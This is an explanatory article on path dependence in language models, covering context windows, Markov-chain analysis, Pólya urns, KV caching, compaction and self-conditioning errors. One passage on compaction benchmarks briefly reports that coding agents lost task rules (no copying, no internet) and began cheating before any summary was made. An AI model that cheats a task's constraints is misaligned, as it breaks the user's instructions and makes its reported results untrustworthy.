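# Path dependence in autoregressive language models: how earlier text in the context window shapes later output

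## What the context window holds, and what path dependence means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each new token it reads the text so far, including its own earlier output, so what it has already written affects what it writes next. Path dependence, a term from economics and political science, means that later outcomes depend on which earlier events occurred and in what order. People apply the term to language models when a model makes a mistake early in a long calculation and keeps making mistakes, or when a conversation goes off course and never fully recovers. Whether the term fits depends on what a model carries forward from one token to the next and on which of the term's several meanings the speaker intends.

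### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually one built by byte-pair encoding, which merges common adjacent symbols. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a toy example in *Large Language Models*. In the string *abcababc*, the most common adjacent pair is *ab*, and replacing it with a new symbol, *d*, gives *dcddc*. The most common pair is then *dc*, and replacing it with *e* gives *ede*, which reduces the original eight symbols to three. Applied to English, the method starts with an alphabet of around a hundred characters and ends with a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

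Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. Multiply these next-token probabilities together and the result is the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The identity is a rule of probability that holds for any sequence. An autoregressive model uses it directly by predicting each token from the tokens before it, then adding the chosen token to the input for the next prediction.

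Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "drink" 0.02 after "I", and "tea" 0.25 after "I drink". The sentence "I drink tea" then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.001. If "like" has a probability of 0.1 after "I", and "tea" 0.05 after "I like", then "I like tea" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. The two sentences are equally likely, but the choice of verb changes the probability that "tea" comes next, which is 0.25 after "I drink" and 0.05 after "I like".

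The model supplies a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step called sampling uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that at temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token. At any temperature, ordinary generation has no step that removes a token after it is picked. A model can write "no, that was wrong", but the mistake stays in the context window, followed by the correction.

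Baptista and colleagues explain that autoregressive language models use one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights) for every position in a text, because a separate set for each position would take far too much data and storage. The weights therefore stay the same from the first token to the ten-thousandth. If a model behaves differently late in a text, the cause has to be its input or the randomness of sampling.

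### Three things that go by the name of memory

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of its Claude models, distinguishes between a model's weights, its context and stored notes. People confuse the three in everyday talk about a model's "memory".

The weights hold what Anthropic calls parametric memory, the facts and habits that a model picked up in training. They stay fixed while the model runs, and a conversation leaves no mark on them. (Path dependence during training, where the order of the examples may shape the weights themselves, is a different matter.)

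The context window is the text a model can read when it predicts the next token, up to a maximum length. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had a maximum of 4,096 tokens, a few pages of prose. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Besides the chat, the window can hold the developer's instructions, definitions of the tools the model can use, documents, search results, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

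Notes and summaries are text that software stores outside the window and puts back later. For example, a user tells Claude a preference and Claude writes it down. When the user starts a new conversation, the software inserts the note before their first message. Compaction works similarly within one conversation. When the window is nearly full, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, discards the original text, and continues from the summary.

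Stored notes therefore affect the model only when they are put into its context. Anything a summary leaves out stops affecting the model unless the model can look it up again. If two different conversations were reduced to the same summary, the model would have identical input from that point on, so their earlier differences would no longer affect it.

The transcript on a user's screen does not reliably show what the context window holds. For example, Anthropic's interface keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but removes it on earlier ones. Two runs can therefore look the same to a reader but give the model different histories, where "history" means the earlier part of the context, including the model's own output. An experiment on the effect of history has to control the text that the model actually receives.

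### A stateless interface and a conversation with state

OpenAI's current developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". This sounds odd to anyone who has used a chatbot, since chatbots respond to what came up ten minutes earlier.

The software around the model resends the whole conversation with each request. The first request contains the user's first message. The second contains that message, the model's reply and the user's second message, and the third adds the model's second reply and the user's third message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, its programming tool, resends the instructions, the project's background material, and every earlier message and tool result with each new message, because the model retains nothing between requests.

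Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the developer. OpenAI has conversation objects that persist across sessions, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The model still needs the same input, and a developer who continues from a stored OpenAI response still pays for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

So "stateless" describes the interface, while the state, meaning whatever about the past is enough to fix the probabilities of everything that comes next, is in the text sent through it. This also means that someone can edit the past. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. Reasoning is an exception, because Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to it and checks them when it is sent back. Being able to edit the past is especially useful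 for research on path dependence, because an experimenter can take a process partway through, change one event in its history, and run it forward again from there, which few other fields allow.

### The key-value cache

The key-value cache is a more technical candidate for hidden memory. Most current models are transformers, layered networks that process each token using the tokens before it. In every layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. A token's key and value stay the same when more text arrives after it, so the software can store them in the cache and reuse them.

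Providers also cache results from one request to the next. OpenAI reuses them only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same content as the old one. If a word near the top changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

Mathematically, the cache contains no information that the text does not. With the weights fixed, the tokens determine every key and value, so anyone who has the tokens can recompute them. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six small models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Always choosing the most likely token, they generated 30 tokens with the cache, then the same number without it by reprocessing the whole sequence at every step. The outputs were identical for all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

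The same researchers proposed a more efficient way to rebuild keys and values, from a single stored list of numbers per token, but it failed on Gemma 3 4B. In 29 of that model's 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent text, and the rebuilding step lacked each token's position within the window. The failure was specific to this shortcut, since recomputing keys and values from the full text gave matching tokens on Gemma too.

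Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) report an apparently opposite finding in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They gave school mathematics problems to three open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 2B) and allowed up to 128 tokens of output. The cached and uncached runs produced different text in every case, even when the sampler always chose the most likely token.

Rounding causes the differences in tokens. Computers that store numbers in 16 bits can get slightly different totals from (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), and the two methods add numbers in different orders. When Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the differences disappeared. Their result can be reconciled with the proof by Qasim and colleagues, which assumes that the operations happen in the same order. Qasim and colleagues also used much shorter runs, so rounding probably had fewer chances to change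 a close choice between tokens.

Commercial services have the same problem because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this as the largest source of variation between answers to the same prompt. Strictly speaking, then, the cache depends on how the machine did the arithmetic as well as on the tokens. The rounding carries no information about the conversation, but it can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and after that two runs of the same prompt continue from different texts.

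### Page's definitions

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. So many typists learned it and so many textbooks taught it that nobody could profitably sell another layout. By the early 2000s scholars were using the term for laws, cities, health insurance and pest control, and the political scientist Scott Page thought it had come to cover several different things. He distinguished them in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), a draft of the article he published as *Path Dependence* (2006).

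Page describes a process as a series of outcomes with a rule that gives the probabilities of the next outcome based on the history so far. Processes differ in how much of that history the rule uses.

In a state-dependent process, every possible history falls into one of a finite number of classes, called states, and the outcome depends only on the current state. For example, if two parties alternate at the top of the ballot, knowing which party was on top last time is enough to predict which comes next.

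Some processes depend on which events occurred but not on their order. Page calls this "phat" dependence, rearranging the letters of "path". His example is a jury whose members announce their opinions one by one. If each juror is swayed only by the number of guilty and not-guilty votes so far, the order of the votes is irrelevant. If jurors also care about who spoke before whom, the process is path dependent in Page's strict sense.

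Any process can be called state dependent if its entire history counts as the state. Page responds that the number of possible histories may be infinite, while his definition allows only finitely many states. This response doesn't apply to a language model with a limited window and a finite vocabulary, which has a huge but finite number of possible contexts. Formally, the whole context is the state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The model is therefore state dependent even though the order of earlier text matters to its output, because the state is that text, in order. It is an open question whether a much smaller description of the text would predict the output just as well.

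Page also distinguishes between history that affects the next outcome and history that affects the long-run distribution of outcomes, which he calls the equilibrium. In parts of early Stuart England, men took turns holding elected office. Who held a seat depended on who had held it before, but over many terms each man held it about equally often, wherever the rotation began. History therefore affected each outcome but not the equilibrium. Page remarks that people who say "history matters" generally mean that it affects the long run, but the evidence they can offer is often only about single outcomes. Research on language models is open to the same criticism, because it is much easier to show that an edit to the context changes the next answer than to show that it changes the long-run distribution of answers.

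### A Pólya urn

Page illustrates his definitions with urns. The standard one, the Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

Each draw from the urn makes the colour drawn more likely on the next draw. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. If the second draw is also red, the chance rises to 3/4.

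The order of the draws, however, makes no difference. The probability of drawing three reds and then a blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The probability of drawing a blue and then three reds is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Both sequences leave four red balls and two blue, so the probabilities for later draws are the same. By Page's definition, the most famous model of path dependence is therefore "phat" rather than path dependent.

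The urn's long-run share of red depends on its history. The share stabilizes as the urn fills, but it can settle anywhere between none and all. Early draws change the share most because the urn holds few balls at that point. The first red raises the chance of drawing red from 50% to 67%, while a red drawn from an urn of a hundred balls, half of them red, raises it by half a percentage point.

Small changes to the rule give quite different behaviour. If we add a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, a first red lowers the chance of another to 1/3. Every draw still depends on the past, but the share of red approaches one half whatever the early draws were. If we instead add balls of the matching colour and double the number each time (one after the first draw, two after the second, four after the third), the order of the draws matters. Red then blue leaves two red balls and three blue,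 so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/5, while blue then red makes it 3/5.

Records of draws from a Pólya urn, however long, can't be used to show that early draws influenced later ones. The same records could have come from flipping a coin with one red side and one blue, whose bias was fixed in advance by picking a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Both produce red, red, red, blue with probability 1/20, and their probabilities match for every other sequence of any length. Early reds cause later ones in the urn, but with the coin they are only a sign of a bias that was there from the start. An intervention can distinguish the two, because adding a red ball to the urn changes later draws, while changing the list of past flips has no effect on the coin.

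### Four different claims

Someone who calls a language model path dependent may be making any of these claims:

1. Its output depends on its context.
2. The route or the order matters even when the relevant information is the same.
3. Its own output reinforces itself, so that having written something makes more of the same likelier.
4. Early choices are hard to reverse.

The factorisation above makes each token depend on the context by construction, and a model without this dependence could not answer a question. An experiment that shows only that output depends on context therefore adds nothing new.

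The claim about routes depends on what counts as "relevant". Word order can change meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so a model ought to respond to those sentences differently. But swapping the two sentences in "Ana is older than Ben. Ben is older than Carl." still leaves Ana the oldest. A model whose answer changed with the swap would show the kind of order dependence that is of interest here. Testing for it requires a task where the facts that bear on the answer are settled independently of the model. In open-ended conversation they rarely are, and a critic can always say that the order was itself informative.

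The problem of the urn and the coin also applies to self-reinforcement. If runs with early errors also have more errors near the end, the early errors may have caused the later ones, a tendency that researchers call self-conditioning. Alternatively, the problem may have been hard throughout, and the early errors were only the first sign of it. Researchers cannot tell which from logs of ordinary use alone. They can learn more by inserting an error into the history of an otherwise identical run, which is possible through interfaces that accept invented assistant messages. To show that it matters whether the error is in the model's own output, they also need to test the same error in a document supplied by the user, where it might do as much damage.

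Reinforcement is neither sufficient nor necessary for early choices to have lasting effects, which Page shows with urns of coloured balls. In one urn, each draw adds a matching ball that is removed after a fixed number of rounds, so the draw's influence expires, much as text loses its direct influence when it drops out of a context window. In another, both colours reinforce themselves but brown does so far more strongly, and the urn ends up almost entirely brown however well the other colour started. A third urn has four colours. Drawing red adds maroon and drawing maroon adds red, with green and brown paired in the same way. Every draw makes its own colour less likely next time, yet the long-run balance between the two pairs still depends on the early draws.

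Irreversibility therefore needs to be measured separately. The natural measure is how often a run that has gone wrong returns to a correct course, and how that chance changes as the wrong text accumulates. A model's mistakes might make it slightly more likely to err at every later step, yet it could still recover most of the time if it sometimes writes a correction and then follows it.

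## The context as the state of a Markov chain

If the whole context is the state of a Markov chain, the mathematics of such chains applies to language models. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) used it to prove that if a model goes on writing forever, the starting text eventually stops affecting the output. Early mistakes can still have lasting effects in practice, because the influence of the starting text can take far longer to fade than any real run lasts, and because real systems break several of the proof's assumptions.

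### States and transitions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens. A state is any sequence of 1 to K tokens. There are V sequences of one token, V² of two, and so on, so the number of states is

V + V² + … + Vᴷ = V(Vᴷ − 1)/(V − 1)

A model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, which gives about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states.

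Each step adds one token to the context and, if the window is full, drops the oldest. In a window of three words, "the cat sat" followed by "on" becomes "cat sat on". The transition matrix is a table with a row and a column for every state, and each entry is the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state in one step. Most entries are zero because one step can't turn, for example, "the cat sat" into "dogs like tea". Each row has V non-zero entries, which are the model's probabilities for the V possible next tokens. In the 14-state example, 28 of the 196 entries are non-zero.

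The equivalence doesn't depend on how the network works. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a short proof for n-gram models, which look up next-token probabilities in a table indexed by the last n − 1 tokens. But the proof needs a fixed limit on the input, so Zekri and colleagues exclude recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers from each token to the next and can retain traces of text from any distance back.

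### The long-run distribution

A stationary distribution gives each context a probability that stays the same after another step. Zekri and colleagues proved that a model's chain has exactly one and approaches it from every prompt. The context grows until it fills the window, which then stays full. At any temperature above zero, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so any full window can follow any other after exactly K steps. A standard result shows that a chain with this property has a single stationary distribution. An n-gram table may give some continuations a probability of zero, which is why *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* has to assume that every context can be reached from every other.

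Zekri and colleagues also bounded the speed of convergence. After n tokens, the probability of any context differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of text written so far, and ε is the smallest probability of moving from any full window to any other in K steps.

This bound is almost useless for real models. A window has Vᴷ possible successors whose probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest probability can't exceed 1/Vᴷ. For GPT-3, the bound stays above one half until the model has written more than 10⁹⁶²⁷ windows of text. Actual convergence could be much faster. A model with GPT-3's vocabulary and window size that ignored its context and picked every token with equal probability would lose all trace of the prompt after one window, but its bound would also stay above one half for more than 10⁹⁶²⁷ windows.

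Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, which raises ε and speeds up convergence. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which each digit is 0 if the previous three have an even sum and 1 otherwise. The model's chain converged after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

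At temperature zero the theorem no longer applies. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would continue 000 with zeros forever and 111 with ones. From 010 or 101 it would alternate between the two digits, and from any of the other four windows it would repeat 0011. The starting digits would permanently determine which pattern it followed. Many applications also prevent the sampler from picking very unlikely tokens, which can likewise make some contexts unreachable from others.

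A model's text can keep changing after the model reaches its stationary distribution, because the distribution describes only how often each context occurs. A series of fair coin flips, for example, is stationary from the start and never settles into a loop. Zekri and colleagues suggest instead that reaching the stationary distribution should send a model into a deterministic loop of repetitions, a well-known fault. But repetition is most common at low temperatures, where the toy model converged most slowly, so a model stuck in a loop has probably not reached its stationary distribution yet.

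### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is just *a* and *b*, and the window holds two tokens. After *aa* the next token is *a* with probability 0.99, and after *bb* it is *b* with probability 0.99. After *ab* or *ba*, each token has probability 0.5.

The chain moves from a matching pair to a mixed one with probability 0.01, and from a mixed pair to a matching one with probability 0.5. In the long run, these moves must be equally frequent, so matching pairs are 50 times as common as mixed ones. By symmetry, the window holds *aa* about 49% of the time, *bb* about 49%, and *ab* and *ba* about 1% each, whatever the starting pair.

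A run that begins with *aa* nevertheless has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing only *a* after 50 more tokens. The influence of the start on the latest token fades over a few hundred tokens:

| Tokens after *aa* | Chance that all of them are *a* | Chance that the latest one is *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 75% |
| 200 | 13% | 53% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50.1% |

The start strongly affects runs of 50 tokens but has almost no effect on the 500th token. In Page's terms, history affects the outcomes but not the equilibrium. The general bound is loose even for this tiny chain. After 500 tokens, it allows the probability of a window to differ from its long-run value by up to 8 percentage points, while the actual difference is less than 0.1 percentage points.

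### Shorter descriptions of the context

A process can be Markov or path dependent depending on how its state is described. In the two-token chain, when the latest token is *a*, the next is also *a* with probability 0.99 if the token before the latest was *a*, and 0.5 if it was *b*. The process is therefore path dependent when the state is only the latest token, but Markov when the state is the last two, because earlier tokens don't change the probabilities of the next one.

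A shorter description of the context can serve as a state if all the contexts that fit it give the same probabilities for the next description. Suppose the description records only whether the two tokens match. A matching pair leads to another matching pair with probability 0.99, whichever letter it contains, and a mixed pair leads to a matching one with probability 0.5, whichever letter comes first. "Matching or mixed" is therefore a Markov chain with two states. It predicts future matches as well as the full context does, but it doesn't help predict which letter comes next.

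People usually describe an agent's progress with a summary that omits most of its context, such as the current version of a program. Two agents can arrive at the same program, one directly and the other after three failed attempts that are still in its context window. If their next edits tend to differ, their progress is path dependent when the state is the program alone, even though each agent is Markov when the state is its full context. A claim that a model is path dependent should therefore specify how it describes the state.

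The full context is also a poor basis for measuring recovery from errors. Until the window fills, the context only grows, so a run cannot return to an earlier state. Recovery has to be measured with a summary of the context, such as whether the current answer is right.

How short an adequate description of the context can be depends on the text. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) studied artificial languages in which every text is the bottom row of a tree. The top token is random, and each token below it depends partly on the one directly above. In one version the tokens are colours, and each must differ from the colour above it. The researchers proved that if the tree branches widely enough relative to the number of colours, a model that reads only a short stretch of recent tokens will almost always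 write a sequence that no valid tree could produce. To generate the language correctly, that model needs a window that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model with a working memory needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of that length, enough to store the tokens on the path from the top of the tree to the current position. Transformers trained on these languages behaved as the theory predicted. A small state can therefore work better than a much larger window of recent text if it contains the right information.

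### Stopping, running out of room and outside input

Language models normally stop by producing a marker that ends the text. Each possible finished text is then a state that the run never leaves. The long-run outcome is a distribution over finished texts that depends on the prompt, so different questions can have different answers. Most runs finish before the window is full, so no old tokens drop out.

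Systems that fill the window rarely delete one token at a time. According to the documentation of Pydantic, which makes a Python library for building AI applications, an over-long request to OpenAI returns an error unless the developer turns on automatic truncation. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found tools that keep only the most recent messages and others that drop messages from the middle. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules for clearing old tool results and old reasoning but keeping the rest of the conversation. If such a rule depends only on the current context, the process is still a Markov chain, but its transitions differ from those in the proof.

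Input from outside the model is a bigger departure from treating the context as the state. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests. It adds the user's messages and the results of its tools to the context. If two agents have identical contexts but the file they open next has different contents for each, their contexts will diverge. The context is therefore only part of the state, which must also include the files, the websites the agent can visit, and whatever determines the user's next message. The transition probabilities may also change over time as the outside world changes.

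### What summarising does to the state

Compaction replaces old text with a summary, which moves a run from a nearly full window to a much shorter context. In the chain that Zekri and colleagues analysed, a run passes through short contexts once, as the window fills, whereas a run with compaction returns to them repeatedly.

There are far more possible histories than short summaries, so many histories must share a summary. *KVMem* (2026) concludes from this that a lossy summary can't guarantee an answer to a later question that depends on the difference between two such histories. In the two-token chain, a summary that kept only the latest token would turn both *aa* and *ba* into *a*, although the next token is *a* with probability 0.99 after one and 0.5 after the other. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of summaries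 become less stable as the context grows, so two runs with the same history can also continue from different summaries.

The agent also has to write the summary before it knows which information it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory, in which Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The shortest summary that lets the agent answer a set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same.

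One experiment compared a real service with the theoretical best. Anthropic's compaction service received a list of 15,000 items and was told that all later questions would be about whether a particular item was on the list. Answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for this problem, made far fewer errors at the same size as the summary. The test is difficult for a written summary because an arbitrary list has no gist to preserve.

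An agent could avoid some of this loss by summarising the full transcript again for every request, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Most agents instead continue from the last summary and later summarise that summary.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the effect on long programming tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate an existing program under three rules: no copying it, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing summaries included a request to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Part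 of the rise may reflect which models compacted most often, but losses can also accumulate because nothing in the context can restore a rule once it is missing from the summary. The missing rules don't explain why agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first compaction.

Task scores were less sensitive. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Salle and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the agent's ability to reread its work from files on disk.

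A user's instructions often exist only in the conversation. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

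## Why a predictor treats its own earlier text as evidence

A text contains clues about who or what produced it, and a language model has to use them to predict the text well. If a recipe begins in French, the rest is probably in French too. In the pretraining text, every word comes from some outside source. When the model generates text, its context also includes its own sampled output, but the same weights process that output in the same way. The model therefore treats words it picked at random as evidence about a source.

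### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning means getting better at a task from examples in the context, with no change to the weights. For example, a model that reads "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:" will probably continue with "lait". In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability follows from how models are trained.

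Training reduces a model's loss, which is summed over every position in a text and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Riechers and colleagues show that the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training data at every position, given all the text before it. A model that ignored a useful clue in that text would have a higher loss than necessary, so its training would be incomplete. If the data are also stationary, meaning their statistics don't depend on position in the text, more context never increases the average uncertainty about the next token.

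The proof applies to any kind of network, but it assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that new text comes from the same distribution as the training text. Real models only come close to that loss, and a user's prompt can easily fall outside that distribution.

Context helps most when the training data mix several sources. In one experiment, half of the training texts mentioned only "Mr. Dursley" and half only "Mr. Wonka". Once either name had appeared in a text, the trained model confidently predicted that the next name would be the same. In another experiment, each training sequence recorded flips of one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. On a fair coin, the trained model's predictions got worse at first, because the first few flips were evidence for a biased coin, and then improved.

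Suppose a model has learned to predict such coins as well as possible, with every bias equally common, and now generates the flips itself. If r of the first n flips were red, the next is red with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2), the same as in the Pólya urn. The model's early flips therefore influence its later ones, even though it learned from coins whose flips were independent.

This is often desirable. If a model randomly chooses to start a story with Mr. Dursley, the story should go on being about him. The same behavior becomes a problem when the text is about facts that don't depend on what the model wrote.

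### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this problem self-delusion and illustrates it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and will always find the prize.

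Now the model chooses box 1 at random, and its context then includes the statement that someone opened box 1. In every record, opening a box was followed by a prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

The location of the prize determined both the expert's choice and the outcome, so the expert's choice was evidence of the location. The model's choice is not, because the model didn't know the location. Ortega and colleagues distinguish between conditioning on an action, which treats it as evidence about its causes, and treating it as an intervention, which allows it to have effects but not to reveal anything about what came before. If θ is the hidden cause, a the action and o what happens next, the two rules are

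conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) marks the action as an intervention. The second rule leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken that action. The rule still uses the outcome, so finding a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

The difference can persist even when the outcomes contradict the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert they imitated pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Under conditioning, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, those odds are then divided by 0.75/0.25 = 3. A failed pull therefore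 doubles the odds in favour of the arm that failed. In one run of 20 rounds, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five rounds paid out. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with intervention ended mainly on the best one.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with language. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and it guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. A larger model trained on more text of the same kind would have the same problem, because the text still wouldn't contain what its writers knew. The problem disappears if the paper's title page is in the context, because the hidden cause is then visible, and conditioning and intervention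 give the same prediction.

### A calculation with two kinds of author

Suppose that 90% of the authors in a model's training data are careful and make errors on 1% of steps, while 10% are careless and make errors on 20%. Before reading anything, a perfect predictor gives the next step an error probability of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9%

Careless authors account for 0.020 of that 0.029, so after one error the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 69%. The probability of another error is then 0.31 × 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.20, or 14.1%. If the model made the error itself and treated it as an intervention, the error would not be evidence about the author, and the probability would stay at 2.9%.

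| Model's own text so far | Chance of an error next, conditioning | Chance of an error next, intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| One error | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| Two errors | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| One error, then 14 correct steps | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 14 correct steps | 1.1% | 2.9% |

It takes about 14 correct steps to cancel the effect of one error. Correct steps are evidence too, so a run that starts well becomes less likely to go wrong.

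Conditioning doesn't raise the average error rate. A perfect predictor that runs on its own output reproduces the statistics of its training data, so about 10% of its runs come to resemble a careless author and 90% a careful one. Averaged over all runs, the error rate is 2.9% at every step. Conditioning also concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Over 100 steps, 33% of runs would contain no errors, compared with 5% under intervention.

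Self-delusion can therefore explain why errors cluster in some runs, but not, by itself, why a model's average accuracy would fall as a text gets longer.

### When a model's own error is real evidence

Ortega and colleagues assume that the model's action carries no information about the hidden cause. That is true of a random choice between two boxes, but an error in a long calculation may well be a sign that the problem is hard. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps in easy problems and 20% in hard ones, a tenth of problems are hard, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now the correct forecast after one error is 14.1%, and 2.9% is too low.

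When a language model generates text in the ordinary way, the probability it gives to an error is also the probability that it writes one, even though correctly predicting errors is not a reason to make them. Someone who finds a mistake in their tax return might also expect more, and so check the rest.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its previous answers in its context. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The researchers suggest that the accumulated answers summarize the model's uncertainty, since they are mostly the same when one option dominates and varied when several are plausible.

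The chained answers were less accurate, though, scoring 50% on a test of common sense, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Accuracy returned to 78% when the researchers started the chain with five answers the model had given independently. Independent answers are a fair sample of the model's answers, whereas each answer in a chain depends on the ones before it. A stable average also doesn't rule out lock-in, because the average would be just as stable if every run repeated its first answer.

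### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The calculation with two kinds of author uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (the probabilities before seeing the evidence) with how well each hypothesis predicts that evidence. Much theoretical work, including *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which task the examples come from, but real models might do something else.

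One way to check whether a model is exactly Bayesian is to change the order of the examples. A sequence is exchangeable if all its orderings are equally probable, so only the collection of items matters, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to independent draws from a source that was itself picked at random. Draws from a Pólya urn, for example, are exchangeable and equivalent to flips of a coin with a random bias. A model whose predictions for coin flips depend on the order of earlier flips can't be exactly Bayesian about such a coin.

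Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, which means a model's average prediction shouldn't change when it adds its own samples. After one red, the urn's chance of red is 2/3. If we don't see the next draw, the chance of red on the draw after it is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is again 2/3.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this property on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. Each model was shown 50 coin flips and generated more. When the models generated 25 flips, most passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, violations were more frequent. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The paper concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

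*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models update on coin flips in a broadly Bayesian way and that most deviations come from poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) reports less accurate updating over 100 flips. Predictions generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became overconfident.

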